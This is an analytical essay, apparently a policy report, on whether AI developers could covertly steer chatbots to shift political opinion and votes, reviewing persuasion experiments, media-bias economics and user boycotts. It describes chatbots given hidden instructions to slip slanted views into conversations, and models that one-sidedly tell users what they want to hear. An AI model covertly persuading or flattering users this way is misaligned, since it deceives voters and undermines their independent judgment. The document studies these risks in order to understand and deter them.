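Covert argument had so little effect partly because few conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then gave all users an economics news story and suggested questions about money, and the figure rose to 60%. Even then, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

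Rarity only partly explains the small effect, because even people who received an argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

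The researchers had chosen an easy subject, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and it fits naturally into conversations about work or money. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations, so a chatbot would almost never have had a natural chance to express a hidden view on it. Velez and colleagues expect covert argument to change opinion even less on a polarised issue or in a major election. But their instruction to the chatbot was cautious, and a developer could also fine-tune a model to be more persuasive.

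The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. We therefore don't know how long the 21-point shift lasted.

### When people ask for help

When someone asks about a policy, a model can give a slanted answer without having to raise the subject itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. The advice does not suggest slant, since it served her stated goal. But she was torn between two candidates and about to vote, and a slanted answer would be most likely to sway someone in that position.

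In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this. They asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, many of them after a three-minute conversation with a model. The conversations looked like ordinary informational chats, but some of the models had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Those models moved people's positions toward that side by 10.6 percentage points more than models without the instruction.

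Models without the instruction had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked ones that leaned left or right on each subject. This is fairly reassuring about the ordinary lean of today's chatbots, at least in a short conversation, but much less so about steering. The researchers recorded each position right after the conversation and did not check whether it lasted.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues gives some idea of how long such an effect might last. Before their main experiment, they paid about 2,900 participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some got a version with a hidden instruction to present social media favourably, and the others got a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later.

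Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied decisions as well as opinions in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 that was either neutral or had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. In one task, each participant acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, then revised the budget after discussing it with the model. Democrats who got the conservative version moved 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave veterans 5.5% more. Republicans who got the liberal version took 6.6% from public safety and gave education 5% more.

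Participants who noticed the slant moved about as much as those who did not. That is only a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice it. The model is also old, and the city budget was imaginary, so participants' choices had no real consequences.

In another task, participants asked the same models about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a kind of marriage that is harder to end. People often moved toward the model's side even when it was not their own party's. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their party. The difference may be due to the subjects, since most Americans have heard their party's arguments about guns and taxes many times, but few have heard any about covenant marriage. If so, a slanted chatbot would sway voters most on local measures and little-known candidates, where they have the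 least information to check it against.

People can also receive slanted help without opening a chatbot. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. The summaries moved attitudes toward what they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also changed support for policies, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on it. The experiment tested health topics rather than party politics, but it resembles filtering more closely than the other experiments do, and far more people see search summaries than ask a chatbot about an election.

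Help with writing may have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. People ask chatbots for drafts more often than they argue with them about politics, so writing help could be a common way for slanted models to shift opinion.

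Current models sometimes give one-sided advice without being told to. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions that have no correct answer. They made each model pick a side, then asked it in a new conversation to help a user who already leaned one way. Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's choice, compared with 16% when the user agreed with it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not present any opinion as its own.

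On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra mostly went along with the user, Claude Sonnet 5 reached no verdict in about 88% of its replies, and Grok 4.6 pushed more toward the side it had picked. All six models could argue either side well when asked, so they would pass a matched-prompt test made up only of requests for arguments. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training, rather than ability, determines how much the side a model picks affects its advice. They measured only the replies, not their effect on readers. Unsteered models had no effect in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a mild push of this kind may not persuade many people.

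### What Fox News did to votes

All of these experiments measure what people say in a survey or do in a game. The best comparison for real votes is an older study, *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan. As Fox News, a conservative television channel, spread across the United States, cable companies added it in about 20% of towns between October 1996 and November 2000. Once the economists had allowed for other differences between towns, which ones got the channel seemed to have little to do with politics, so they could compare how voting changed in towns with and without it.

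Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News was available. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel had persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on who counts as a viewer. If the audience was smaller, Fox must have persuaded a larger share of it to produce the same change in the vote.

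A slanted chatbot could in principle have an effect of similar size, but the two are only loosely comparable. Fox broadcast politics all day to people who had chosen to watch it, in some towns for as long as four years. A chatbot user may ask one political question a month and otherwise want help with things like recipes and spreadsheets. But a chatbot's slant may be harder to notice than a channel's.

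### From an experiment to an electorate

The effect on an election depends on how many people receive the slanted answers as well as on how persuasive the answers are. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

change in one side's vote share = *a* × *d* × *p*

Here *a* is the share of voters who ask chatbots about the election, *d* is the share of them who use one developer's chatbot, and *p* is the change in support among those users, in percentage points. *p* has to come from an experiment that measured how many people supported a side, so we can't use Hackenburg and colleagues' figure of 14 points, which is a shift on a scale.

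The Pew Research Center's October 2026 figure for *a* is 8% of adults. For *d*, The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports another Pew survey, in which 49% of adults used chatbots and the figure for ChatGPT was 44%. If both are shares of all adults, about 90% of chatbot users use ChatGPT. This is a high estimate for *d*, because many of them also use other chatbots and may ask those about politics instead. The value of *p* from Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment is 10.6.

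Out of a million voters, 80,000 would then ask a chatbot about the election, and 72,000 of them would ask ChatGPT. If OpenAI had steered it as strongly as the researchers steered their models, about 7,600 of them would change their choice, or 0.76% of the electorate. If they all switched from one candidate to the other, the gap would change by twice as much, about 1.5 percentage points.

Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers.

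| Assumption | Calculation | Change in one side's vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of voters ask, and steering works as in the experiment | 8% × 90% × 10.6 | 0.8 points |
| 15% of voters ask, as in a poll from May 2026 | 15% × 90% × 10.6 | 1.4 points |
| Only people who want suggestions about how to choose are affected | 3.2% × 90% × 10.6 | 0.3 points |
| A slanted answer works only as well as a campaign advertisement | 8% × 90% × 0.7 to 2.3 | 0.05 to 0.2 points |
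| The effect fades as it did over 5 to 10 months in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up | 0.8 × 15% | 0.1 points |
| ChatGPT slips its view into other conversations with all its users | 44% × 1 | 0.4 points, but possibly none |

The advertisement figures come from two earlier studies that Aldahoul and colleagues used as benchmarks. That row may be the most realistic for a presidential or Senate race, because people change their vote less easily than their opinion of a policy they have just discussed. For a smaller developer, the numbers shrink in proportion to its share of users. If a tenth of the people asking about an election used its chatbot, the 0.8 points would become less than 0.1.

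The estimate in the last row is the least certain. Covert remarks persuade very few people, but they could reach everyone who uses the chatbot, including people who never ask about politics. The estimate for them is about half the one for steered answers to election questions. It assumes that a remark about a candidate would work as well as one about basic income, which Velez and colleagues doubt.

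None of these changes would overturn a ten-point win, but some would decide a very close race. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

### Why the real effect could be smaller or larger

The main reason to expect a small effect is that few conversations with AI are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyses Anthropic's usage data, reports that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice. But these figures are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people ask for advice. Someone who has 500 conversations a year and asks for voting advice in one of them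 barely affects the percentage, yet that one conversation could be enough to influence their vote.

Most people also hear about politics from other sources. An answer that omits a candidate's scandal can have little effect on opinion if the scandal is on television every night. Different models' slants may also cancel out, since OpenAI's model and Grok mostly favoured opposite parties in Convovo's test. They would not cancel exactly, because many more people use ChatGPT than Grok.

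A conversation's effect on opinion fades with time, so one in January would influence a November vote less than one the night before. Interest in politics also rises near elections. In states with primaries in May 2026, the political share of Claude conversations grew by about 20%.

Repeated exposure over years might have a larger effect than any experiment has measured. Velez and colleagues did not see the covert effect grow over eight weeks, but people in the covert group had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. That is too few to show what would happen to someone who asked the same slanted chatbot about the news every morning for five years. The effect of Fox News suggests that long exposure can matter, though nobody has run an experiment that long with a chatbot.

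How much people trust a model could raise or lower its influence. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI more were generally moved more by the search summaries. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave some participants information suggesting that a model was slanted, including facts about Sam Altman's donations and public statements. Their paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a model persuades people less when they believe it is politically biased. A developer with a reputation for neutrality could therefore move opinion more with a slanted model than Musk, whose politics are well known, could with Grok.

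The effect also depends on who is asking. Velez and colleagues think that people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be politically engaged, and such people rarely change their minds. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* suggests that chatbot users may be easier to persuade. The voters who planned to use chatbots were disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian, and some of these groups have been among the easiest to persuade in recent elections. Both could be true if the heaviest users are committed partisans and the occasional ones are undecided. The calculation treats all users alike, so it would understate the effect in a race where most of the undecided voters were asking a chatbot.

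Most of the experiments tested models that argued for something, but a developer could also steer opinion by making the model leave information out, which is harder to measure.

*AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the non-profit States United found no factual errors in ChatGPT's answers about elections, but that ChatGPT left out the list of candidates in 88.9% of answers about who was running for governor. Leaving out the list does not necessarily favour either party, though it probably helps candidates whom voters already know. An experiment that asks for people's opinions before and after a conversation could easily miss this effect, because a voter who has never heard of a candidate has no opinion of them to change.

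## Does the risk of losing users keep developers honest?

A developer has a commercial reason not to steer its model. People who ask a chatbot about a policy or a candidate mostly want a correct answer. If they learn that the answers favour the owner's side, some will cancel their subscriptions and switch to a rival. To show how much news outlets fear for their reputations, *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) quotes a former chief executive of Tupperware. When two senior editors of the *New York Times* resigned in 2003 over a reporter's invented stories, the executive said that every company needs credibility, but "a media company has nothing else to sell".

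Users seem to value fairness. In a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, people preferred answers from models told to be neutral. But an owner who steers a model loses money only if users notice the slant and care enough to leave. Even then, the owner may think the influence is worth more than the lost revenue.

### What steering costs an owner

Gentzkow and colleagues model this trade-off mathematically, using a news outlet whose owner has political aims. The truth is equally likely to favour the left or the right. Each person must choose an action, such as a vote, and benefits if it matches the truth. The outlet gets evidence that is usually correct and reports it as pointing left or right. Following the outlet takes time, and some people can spare it more easily than others. Each person therefore follows the outlet only if its reports improve their choices enough to justify the time.

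Suppose the owner is on the left and can misreport facts that favour the right. Four quantities matter:

- β is the share of these unfavourable facts that the owner misreports.
- α is what the owner would pay to have one more person take the left-wing action.
- ρ is the revenue from each user.
- *k* is the share of the public that would use an honest outlet.

If the cost of people's time is spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, the formula for a single outlet simplifies to

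payoff = α/2 + *k*(1 − β)(αβ/2 + ρ)

The first term accounts for the half of the public that would take the left-wing action anyway. The audience is *k*(1 − β) because every misreported fact makes the outlet less useful and drives some people away. The last bracket is what each remaining user is worth to the owner, including the revenue ρ and the value of the owner's influence. Half of the evidence favours the right, so misreporting a share β of it changes the action of β/2 of the users.

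Raising β gives the owner more influence over each user but leaves fewer users to influence. The best choice for the owner is

β = 1/2 − ρ/α

or zero if that is negative. An owner who would pay less than twice the revenue from one user to change one person's action therefore reports honestly. If α = 4ρ, the owner misreports a quarter of the unfavourable facts and a quarter of the audience leaves. Even an owner who cares nothing about money stops at half, because people who learn nothing useful from an outlet stop using it, and the owner can no longer influence them.

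Filtering is harder to deter than misreporting. In the filtering version of the model, the outlet summarises mixed evidence, and the owner chooses how strong the evidence must be before the summary favours the right. Moving that threshold slightly changes only the closest calls, where the summary was least useful anyway, so hardly anyone leaves. Gentzkow and colleagues conclude that a single outlet will filter at least a little if its owner has any political preference.

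Nobody has measured α or ρ for a chatbot, but some figures give a rough idea. Just over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. More than nine in ten users therefore bring in revenue only through advertising. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that the number of advertisements shown in ChatGPT grew more than sevenfold between March and May. In the model, this growth makes honesty more attractive, because OpenAI now loses money when a free user leaves.

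Musk seems to value political influence highly compared with the revenue from Grok's users. Grok's mobile app earned $6.8 million in August 2025 after app store fees (Ariel, 2025, *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer*). At that rate, it would take more than five years to earn the $445 million that Musk gave to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms. This comparison is rough because Grok also earns money outside the app. But the fear of losing revenue probably restrains an owner who already spends hundreds of millions on elections much less than one who mainly wants profit.

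The model also assumes that people use the outlet only for news. But few conversations with chatbots are political, and someone who distrusts a chatbot on politics can read about politics elsewhere and still use it to write emails and code. The developer then loses influence over that person but no revenue. If every dissatisfied user did this, ρ would no longer affect the owner's decision, and any owner with a political aim would misreport half of the unfavourable facts.

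### When users do not know about the slant

In the model, the owner commits to a level of slant that everyone knows. An owner who secretly steers a chatbot relies on users being unaware of it. A small change to the formula shows how much users' knowledge matters, though the change is only an illustration and does not come from Gentzkow and colleagues or from other research.

Let *d* be the share of users who know about the slant. The others treat the answers as honest and stay. The audience is then *k*(1 − *d*β), and the owner's payoff and best choice become

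payoff = α/2 + *k*(1 − *d*β)(αβ/2 + ρ)

β = 1/(2*d*) − ρ/α, kept between 0 and 1

The table compares an audience in which everyone knows with one in which only half do, again for an owner with α = 4ρ. It omits the fixed α/2 and sets the payoff from honesty at 100.

| Unfavourable facts misreported | Audience kept if everyone knows | Owner's payoff if everyone knows | Audience kept if half know | Owner's payoff if half know |
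|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| A quarter | 75% | 113 | 88% | 131 |
| Half | 50% | 100 | 75% | 150 |
| Three quarters | 25% | 63 | 63% | 156 |
| All | 0% | 0 | 50% | 150 |

When only half the users know about the slant, the same owner misreports three quarters of the unfavourable facts instead of one quarter. The owner loses more users, about 38% instead of 25%, but changes the actions of two and a half times as many people. The users who leave all knew about the slant, so only one in five of those who remain knows about it, and there are fewer people to complain.

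An owner stays honest only if α, the value it places on a changed action, is less than 2*d*ρ, where d is the share of users who know and ρ is the revenue from one user. If one user in ten knows, the owner must value a changed action at less than a fifth of the revenue from one user, compared with less than twice that revenue if everyone knows.

A fixed *d* is unrealistic, because people are more likely to notice a heavy slant than a light one. Suppose instead that *d* always equals β, so that 10% of users know if the owner misreports 10% of the unfavourable facts. An owner with α = 4ρ would then misreport about 43% and lose 19% of the audience. More importantly, a very small slant would drive away almost no users, so any owner with a political aim would introduce some slant, and the fear of losing users would only limit how much.

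Users can punish only a slant that somebody has discovered. Journalists, researchers, former employees and outside auditors can all raise *d*.

### Why competition helps in theory

Adding a second outlet to the original model removes the distortion completely. Suppose two outlets each misreport a quarter of the unfavourable facts and share the audience equally. If one cuts its misreporting to 24%, everyone prefers it, so it doubles its audience while losing hardly any influence over each user. The other outlet must then misreport even less, and this continues until both are honest. This happens even if both owners support the same party.

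There is some evidence of this effect in journalism. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that television news treated George W. Bush and Al Gore more equally before the 2000 election in places where stations faced more competition. They also show that adding outlets may not help if one company owns them all.

Other versions of the theory are less reassuring. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a model by Brocas, Carrillo and Wilkie in which an outlet can also drown out its rival's reports. In that model, two outlets are not enough to keep them honest, but four are, with two on each side, because each has to compete on accuracy with another outlet that shares its politics. Grok has no such competitor among the chatbots discussed so far. Only Gab also markets its chatbot as conservative, and its answers mostly favor the left. Conservatives who want a chatbot that shares their politics but is more accurate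 than Grok therefore have few alternatives.

In a model by Anderson and McLaren, a media owner can hide unwelcome news even from fully rational readers, who cannot tell whether the outlet suppressed a fact or never had it. Chatbot users have the same problem. If an answer about a candidate omits a scandal, the chatbot may not have found it, may have run out of space, or may have learned to leave it out.

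### Users who want to hear that they are right

Competition gives people more of what they want, and they may not want a balanced answer. In a 2005 paper, the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed that readers like news that confirms their beliefs. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* gives their example of two newspapers reporting a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%, each in a way that pleases its own readers. One runs the headline "Recession fears grow" over a photograph of people queuing for benefits. The other writes that the rate "inched up" and quotes a strategist who expects higher profits.

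Mullainathan compares the market to a long beach where people want ice cream. A single seller would set up in the middle, within reach of everyone. Two sellers in the middle could compete only on price, so they move apart and each serves one end. Newspapers move left and right for the same reason, and each can charge more because the alternative is far from its readers' views. In the model, outlets can become more extreme than their most extreme readers.

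This last result may not apply to chatbots, because most users pay nothing, so developers have less reason to avoid competing on price. But users may still prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Most models lean the same way today, so developers have not yet divided the public between them. Grok is the clearest attempt to win users at one end of the political spectrum.

Wanting an adviser with similar politics can also be rational. A voter might choose the Republican unless the evidence against that candidate is strong. A chatbot that recommends the Democrat only on strong evidence suits this voter better than a centrist one, which would sometimes recommend the Democrat on evidence the voter finds too weak. Gentzkow and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Randall Calvert. It explains why people would want an adviser that filters information, but not why they would want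 false reports, which make an adviser less useful to everyone.

In the same theory, a company that owns two outlets gives each group of readers the slant it likes, just as two competitors would. A chatbot that remembers its users can adjust its slant to suit each one, though the Algorithms+Elections Project found only a small shift of this kind in ChatGPT. A developer that wanted to steer opinion could use the same ability to give slanted answers only to people who seemed unlikely to notice or object. That would lower *d*, and critics who tested the chatbot from their own accounts might find nothing wrong.

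### Users who mistake agreement for accuracy

Users who want only the truth can also reward slanted answers, because they often have to judge an answer by what they already believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper reporting the discovery of cold fusion. A reader who thinks such a discovery very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper is unreliable. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy may therefore hold back a surprising story even if it believes the story is true.

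They work this out for an outlet that wants readers to think it is always right. Suppose readers believe with probability *p* that the truth favours the right, and the outlet's evidence is correct with probability π. In equilibrium, the outlet misreports this share of the evidence that contradicts its readers:

β = (2*p* − 1)(1 − π) / [*p*(1 − π) + π(1 − *p*)]

If the evidence is correct 80% of the time and readers are 60% sure of their view, the outlet misreports about 9% of the evidence against that view. If readers are 75% sure, it misreports about 29%. The owner in this model has no political aim and distorts the evidence only to keep readers' trust.

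Fear of losing customers once made newspapers in the American South worse. According to a 1938 study that Gentzkow and Shapiro quote, the editors all personally opposed mob violence, yet their editorials almost always condoned lynching because the papers depended on local readers for revenue.

More recent surveys show a similar pattern. Nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reports, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. People might judge chatbots the same way. If so, a developer that trained its model on users' ratings could teach it to agree with users without anyone ordering a political change.

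The distortion shrinks when people soon learn the truth. Readers quickly see when a newspaper has wrongly predicted a win for the home team, and sports columnists do not in fact favour their local teams much in their forecasts. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline also risks quick exposure. But voters may wait years to find out what a tariff did to prices, and even then economists may disagree. The risk of losing users therefore deters false answers about voting procedures more than slanted answers about which candidate to choose.

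### Is it easy to leave?

Switching chatbots looks fairly easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a survey of 237 users, many of whom used two or three chatbots. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main chatbot, 11 had switched from ChatGPT. Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes a survey of 1,999 American users, four in five of whom had tried a second chatbot. Stored conversations and preferences make leaving harder, though Claude now lets new users import their memory from other chatbots.

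Most of this movement between chatbots has little to do with politics. About 43% of the people in Zou's survey used different chatbots for different tasks. Claude was the main choice for 33% of coding but 7% of users overall. Someone might move their programming to Claude and keep asking ChatGPT about elections because it is already on their phone. Using two chatbots helps against slant only if the user asks both the same political question, which few people have a reason to do.

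### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest known loss of chatbot users over politics began on the last weekend of February 2026. That Friday, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract worth $200 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to delete ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that many supporters also cited Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump group.

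The initial reaction was strong. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and from March 1 to 5 it had more daily downloads than ChatGPT.

The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but that left them only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall may have been the usual weekend dip. Website visits fell further, by 17% from the previous week. QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million pledges by March 5, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. That was about one for every 600 weekly users, and those who pledged may not have left.

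The boycott lasted longer than a weekend. Removals peaked in the week of March 9 to 15, at about three times their normal level, according to Huang. ChatGPT has had more daily downloads than Claude since March 5, but by a much smaller margin than before. Across phones and the web, ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below half for the first time in March and was 46.4% by May, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*.

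ChatGPT was losing market share well before the boycott. Its share of the American app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, or about two percentage points a month, according to Fortune (2026), which used data from the research company Apptopia. By April its share was 38.1%, a fall of about 2.4 points a month, according to the May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The boycott may have sped up the decline a little. Google's Gemini, which comes with Android phones, had taken many of the users ChatGPT lost.

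Claude gained more clearly, rising from 1.5% of the American market in January to 13.1% in April. Anthropic's advertising probably explains part of this rise. The company spent almost 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. Some of the new interest faded. Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91% to 2.66% in April, TechRadar reports.

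OpenAI missed several sales targets in 2026, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) links this to Anthropic's success with programmers and businesses. ChatGPT kept growing even as its share fell. It had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million individual subscribers in February, according to Search Engine Land, and has since gained about 300 million weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business", and the later figures support that view.

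People left ChatGPT over a contract and a donation, both of which they could learn about without testing its answers. OpenAI had announced the contract itself. People would discover covert steering slowly, if at all, and the developer could deny it. The boycott therefore shows what users may do once they know about something they dislike, but it is little evidence of whether they would find out about covert steering.

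The boycott's supporters objected to OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration, although ChatGPT's answers leaned left in most tests. A developer that feared another such boycott would have a reason to please left-leaning users, but not necessarily to make its answers more accurate.

### What happened to Grok

Grok comes closer to a test of whether users punish slanted answers, because anyone who read the news could know what happened. In July 2025, its praise of Hitler made news around the world, and its political answers moved to the right within days.

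Grok nevertheless grew after the release of Grok 4 on July 9. Its daily revenue on iPhones rose by 325% within two days, to $419,000, according to MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*. Daily downloads reached 197,000 in mid-July, up from 52,000 before the release. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore and Zhao, 2025) reports that mobile use of Grok rose by nearly 40% in July. Grok's monthly app revenue rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August, and Ariel found no competitor that grew as fast.

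The timing makes it impossible to isolate the scandal's effect. Grok 4 came out the day after the antisemitic posts. On July 14, xAI added animated companions, including an especially popular one, and Musk promoted all of this to his followers on X. Grok might have grown faster without the scandal, and some people may have left while more arrived. But any loss was too small to outweigh the gains from a new model and a few popular features, so an owner looking at these figures would have seen little reason to fear users' reaction to slanted answers.

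Grok did lose users in 2026. Its downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in Social Media Today. Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that Grok's daily mobile users fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, and that it dropped from second to fifth place among chatbot apps between January and April.

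This decline followed a different scandal. In January, people used Grok to make thousands of sexualised images of real people every hour without their consent. Downloads peaked during the scandal and fell after the company restricted some functions to paying users. Disgust may have driven some people away, but many had apparently come for the feature that caused the outrage. None of these figures is evidence that users left because of Grok's politics.

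### Owners who accepted the loss

Newspapers and television have had politically active owners for much longer, and their audiences reacted very differently in two recent cases. In October 2024, eleven days before the presidential election, the *Washington Post* announced that it would no longer endorse presidential candidates. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, made the decision after the editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. NPR reported that more than 200,000 people cancelled their subscriptions within three days. The total soon reached about 250,000, roughly a tenth of all subscribers.

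This was a far larger share than ChatGPT seems to have lost, and almost everything about the case favoured a strong reaction. Readers learned of the decision at once, knew who had made it, and paid for the newspaper largely because of its political coverage. Bezos still did not reverse the decision. Four months later, he told the opinion section to write in support of personal liberties and free markets. The *Post* was already losing money, and Bezos could easily afford to lose more. In the model's terms, a very rich owner can have an α so high that even a large and well-informed audience cannot change the outcome.

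The Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns local television stations across the United States, made a quieter change. *Local News and National Politics* (2019), by the political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, compared news programmes on stations that Sinclair bought in 2017, before and after the purchase, with other news programmes in the same local markets. The comparison matters because viewers in each market saw the same local events and could change the channel to a competitor.

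After the purchases, the stations covered more national politics and less local politics, and their coverage moved significantly to the right. They lost only a small part of their audience, although the alternatives were free and easy to switch to. Perhaps the viewers who stayed did not notice, did not mind, or cared more about the weather forecast and a familiar presenter. The study's results do not show which of these explanations is right.

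Sinclair may also have had a financial reason for the change. Showing one national report on many stations costs less than sending reporters to each city council. If Sinclair saved more this way than it lost in advertising revenue when viewers left, it didn't lose money by moving to the right. AI developers have a similar advantage because editing a system prompt costs very little.

Sinclair's case is the better guide to a quietly steered chatbot because the change was gradual and unannounced, in a product that people used for other reasons. But local news programmes cover politics every evening, while many people rarely ask a chatbot about it, so those people would have even fewer chances to notice a slant.

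### Punishing the wrong developer

The threat of losing users encourages honesty only if people punish developers that steer answers more harshly than those that don't. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* gives a reason to doubt that they do. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training favoured the party they opposed.

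The strongest version of this warning reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%. Participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning and by 0.86 points with it. The warning also reduced the share who completely abandoned the belief from 34% to 22%. Warned participants wrote more, argued more, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. They also trusted chatbots slightly less in general.

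Everyone talked to the same model with the same instructions, so the difference came only from what people had heard about it. Democrats and Republicans reacted to opposite accusations against the model, and the researchers found no clear difference between the parties in how much the warning mattered. People responded when they thought the model favored the other side, but a general warning that AI systems may be biased had almost no effect.

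A politician or competitor can therefore damage an honest developer's reputation by calling its model biased, while a developer that quietly steers its model's answers keeps its reputation. If honest developers are accused anyway, they gain less from being honest. A false accusation may even push a developer to slant its answers toward its accusers. The experiment measured attitudes a few minutes after one conversation and did not check whether anyone stopped using ChatGPT, so it is limited evidence about the market.

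Trust also explains only a small part of people's choice of chatbot. Among the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%. Among Claude's own users, 76% placed it in their top three for trust, compared with 41% of people who had only heard of it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. The survey was mostly about the handling of private information, so trust in political answers might follow a different pattern.

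One part of the survey comes closer to measuring what people would pay for answers free of outside influence. Zou had participants choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and features. Their choices implied that they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored content in answers. That is a substantial amount for a service most people use free, although people often say they would pay more than they really would. Each plan also stated whether it contained sponsored content, while a steered chatbot would come with no such label.

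In the same survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their own chatbot's developer trained on them. Those who did know took more steps to protect themselves, and knowledge predicted this better than concern did. If the same share of users, 40%, knew about a political slant, *d* would be 0.4, and the owner in the earlier example would misreport every unfavourable fact. The figure for a hidden slant could easily be lower, because users can't look it up as they can developers' published rules on training data.

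## Can governments police slant without imposing their own?

A government can look for slant that users would never find. A consumer protection agency can demand a company's internal instructions and messages, which customers and journalists cannot. But its officials have politics too, and may call an answer biased because it embarrasses them. Since July 2025, the American government has set political conditions for the models it buys and proposed treating undisclosed steering as a kind of false advertising.

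### What the government buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the order's ban on models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

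The order allows some political judgments if the developer is open about them. A vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt, as the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) note in a joint comment to the government.

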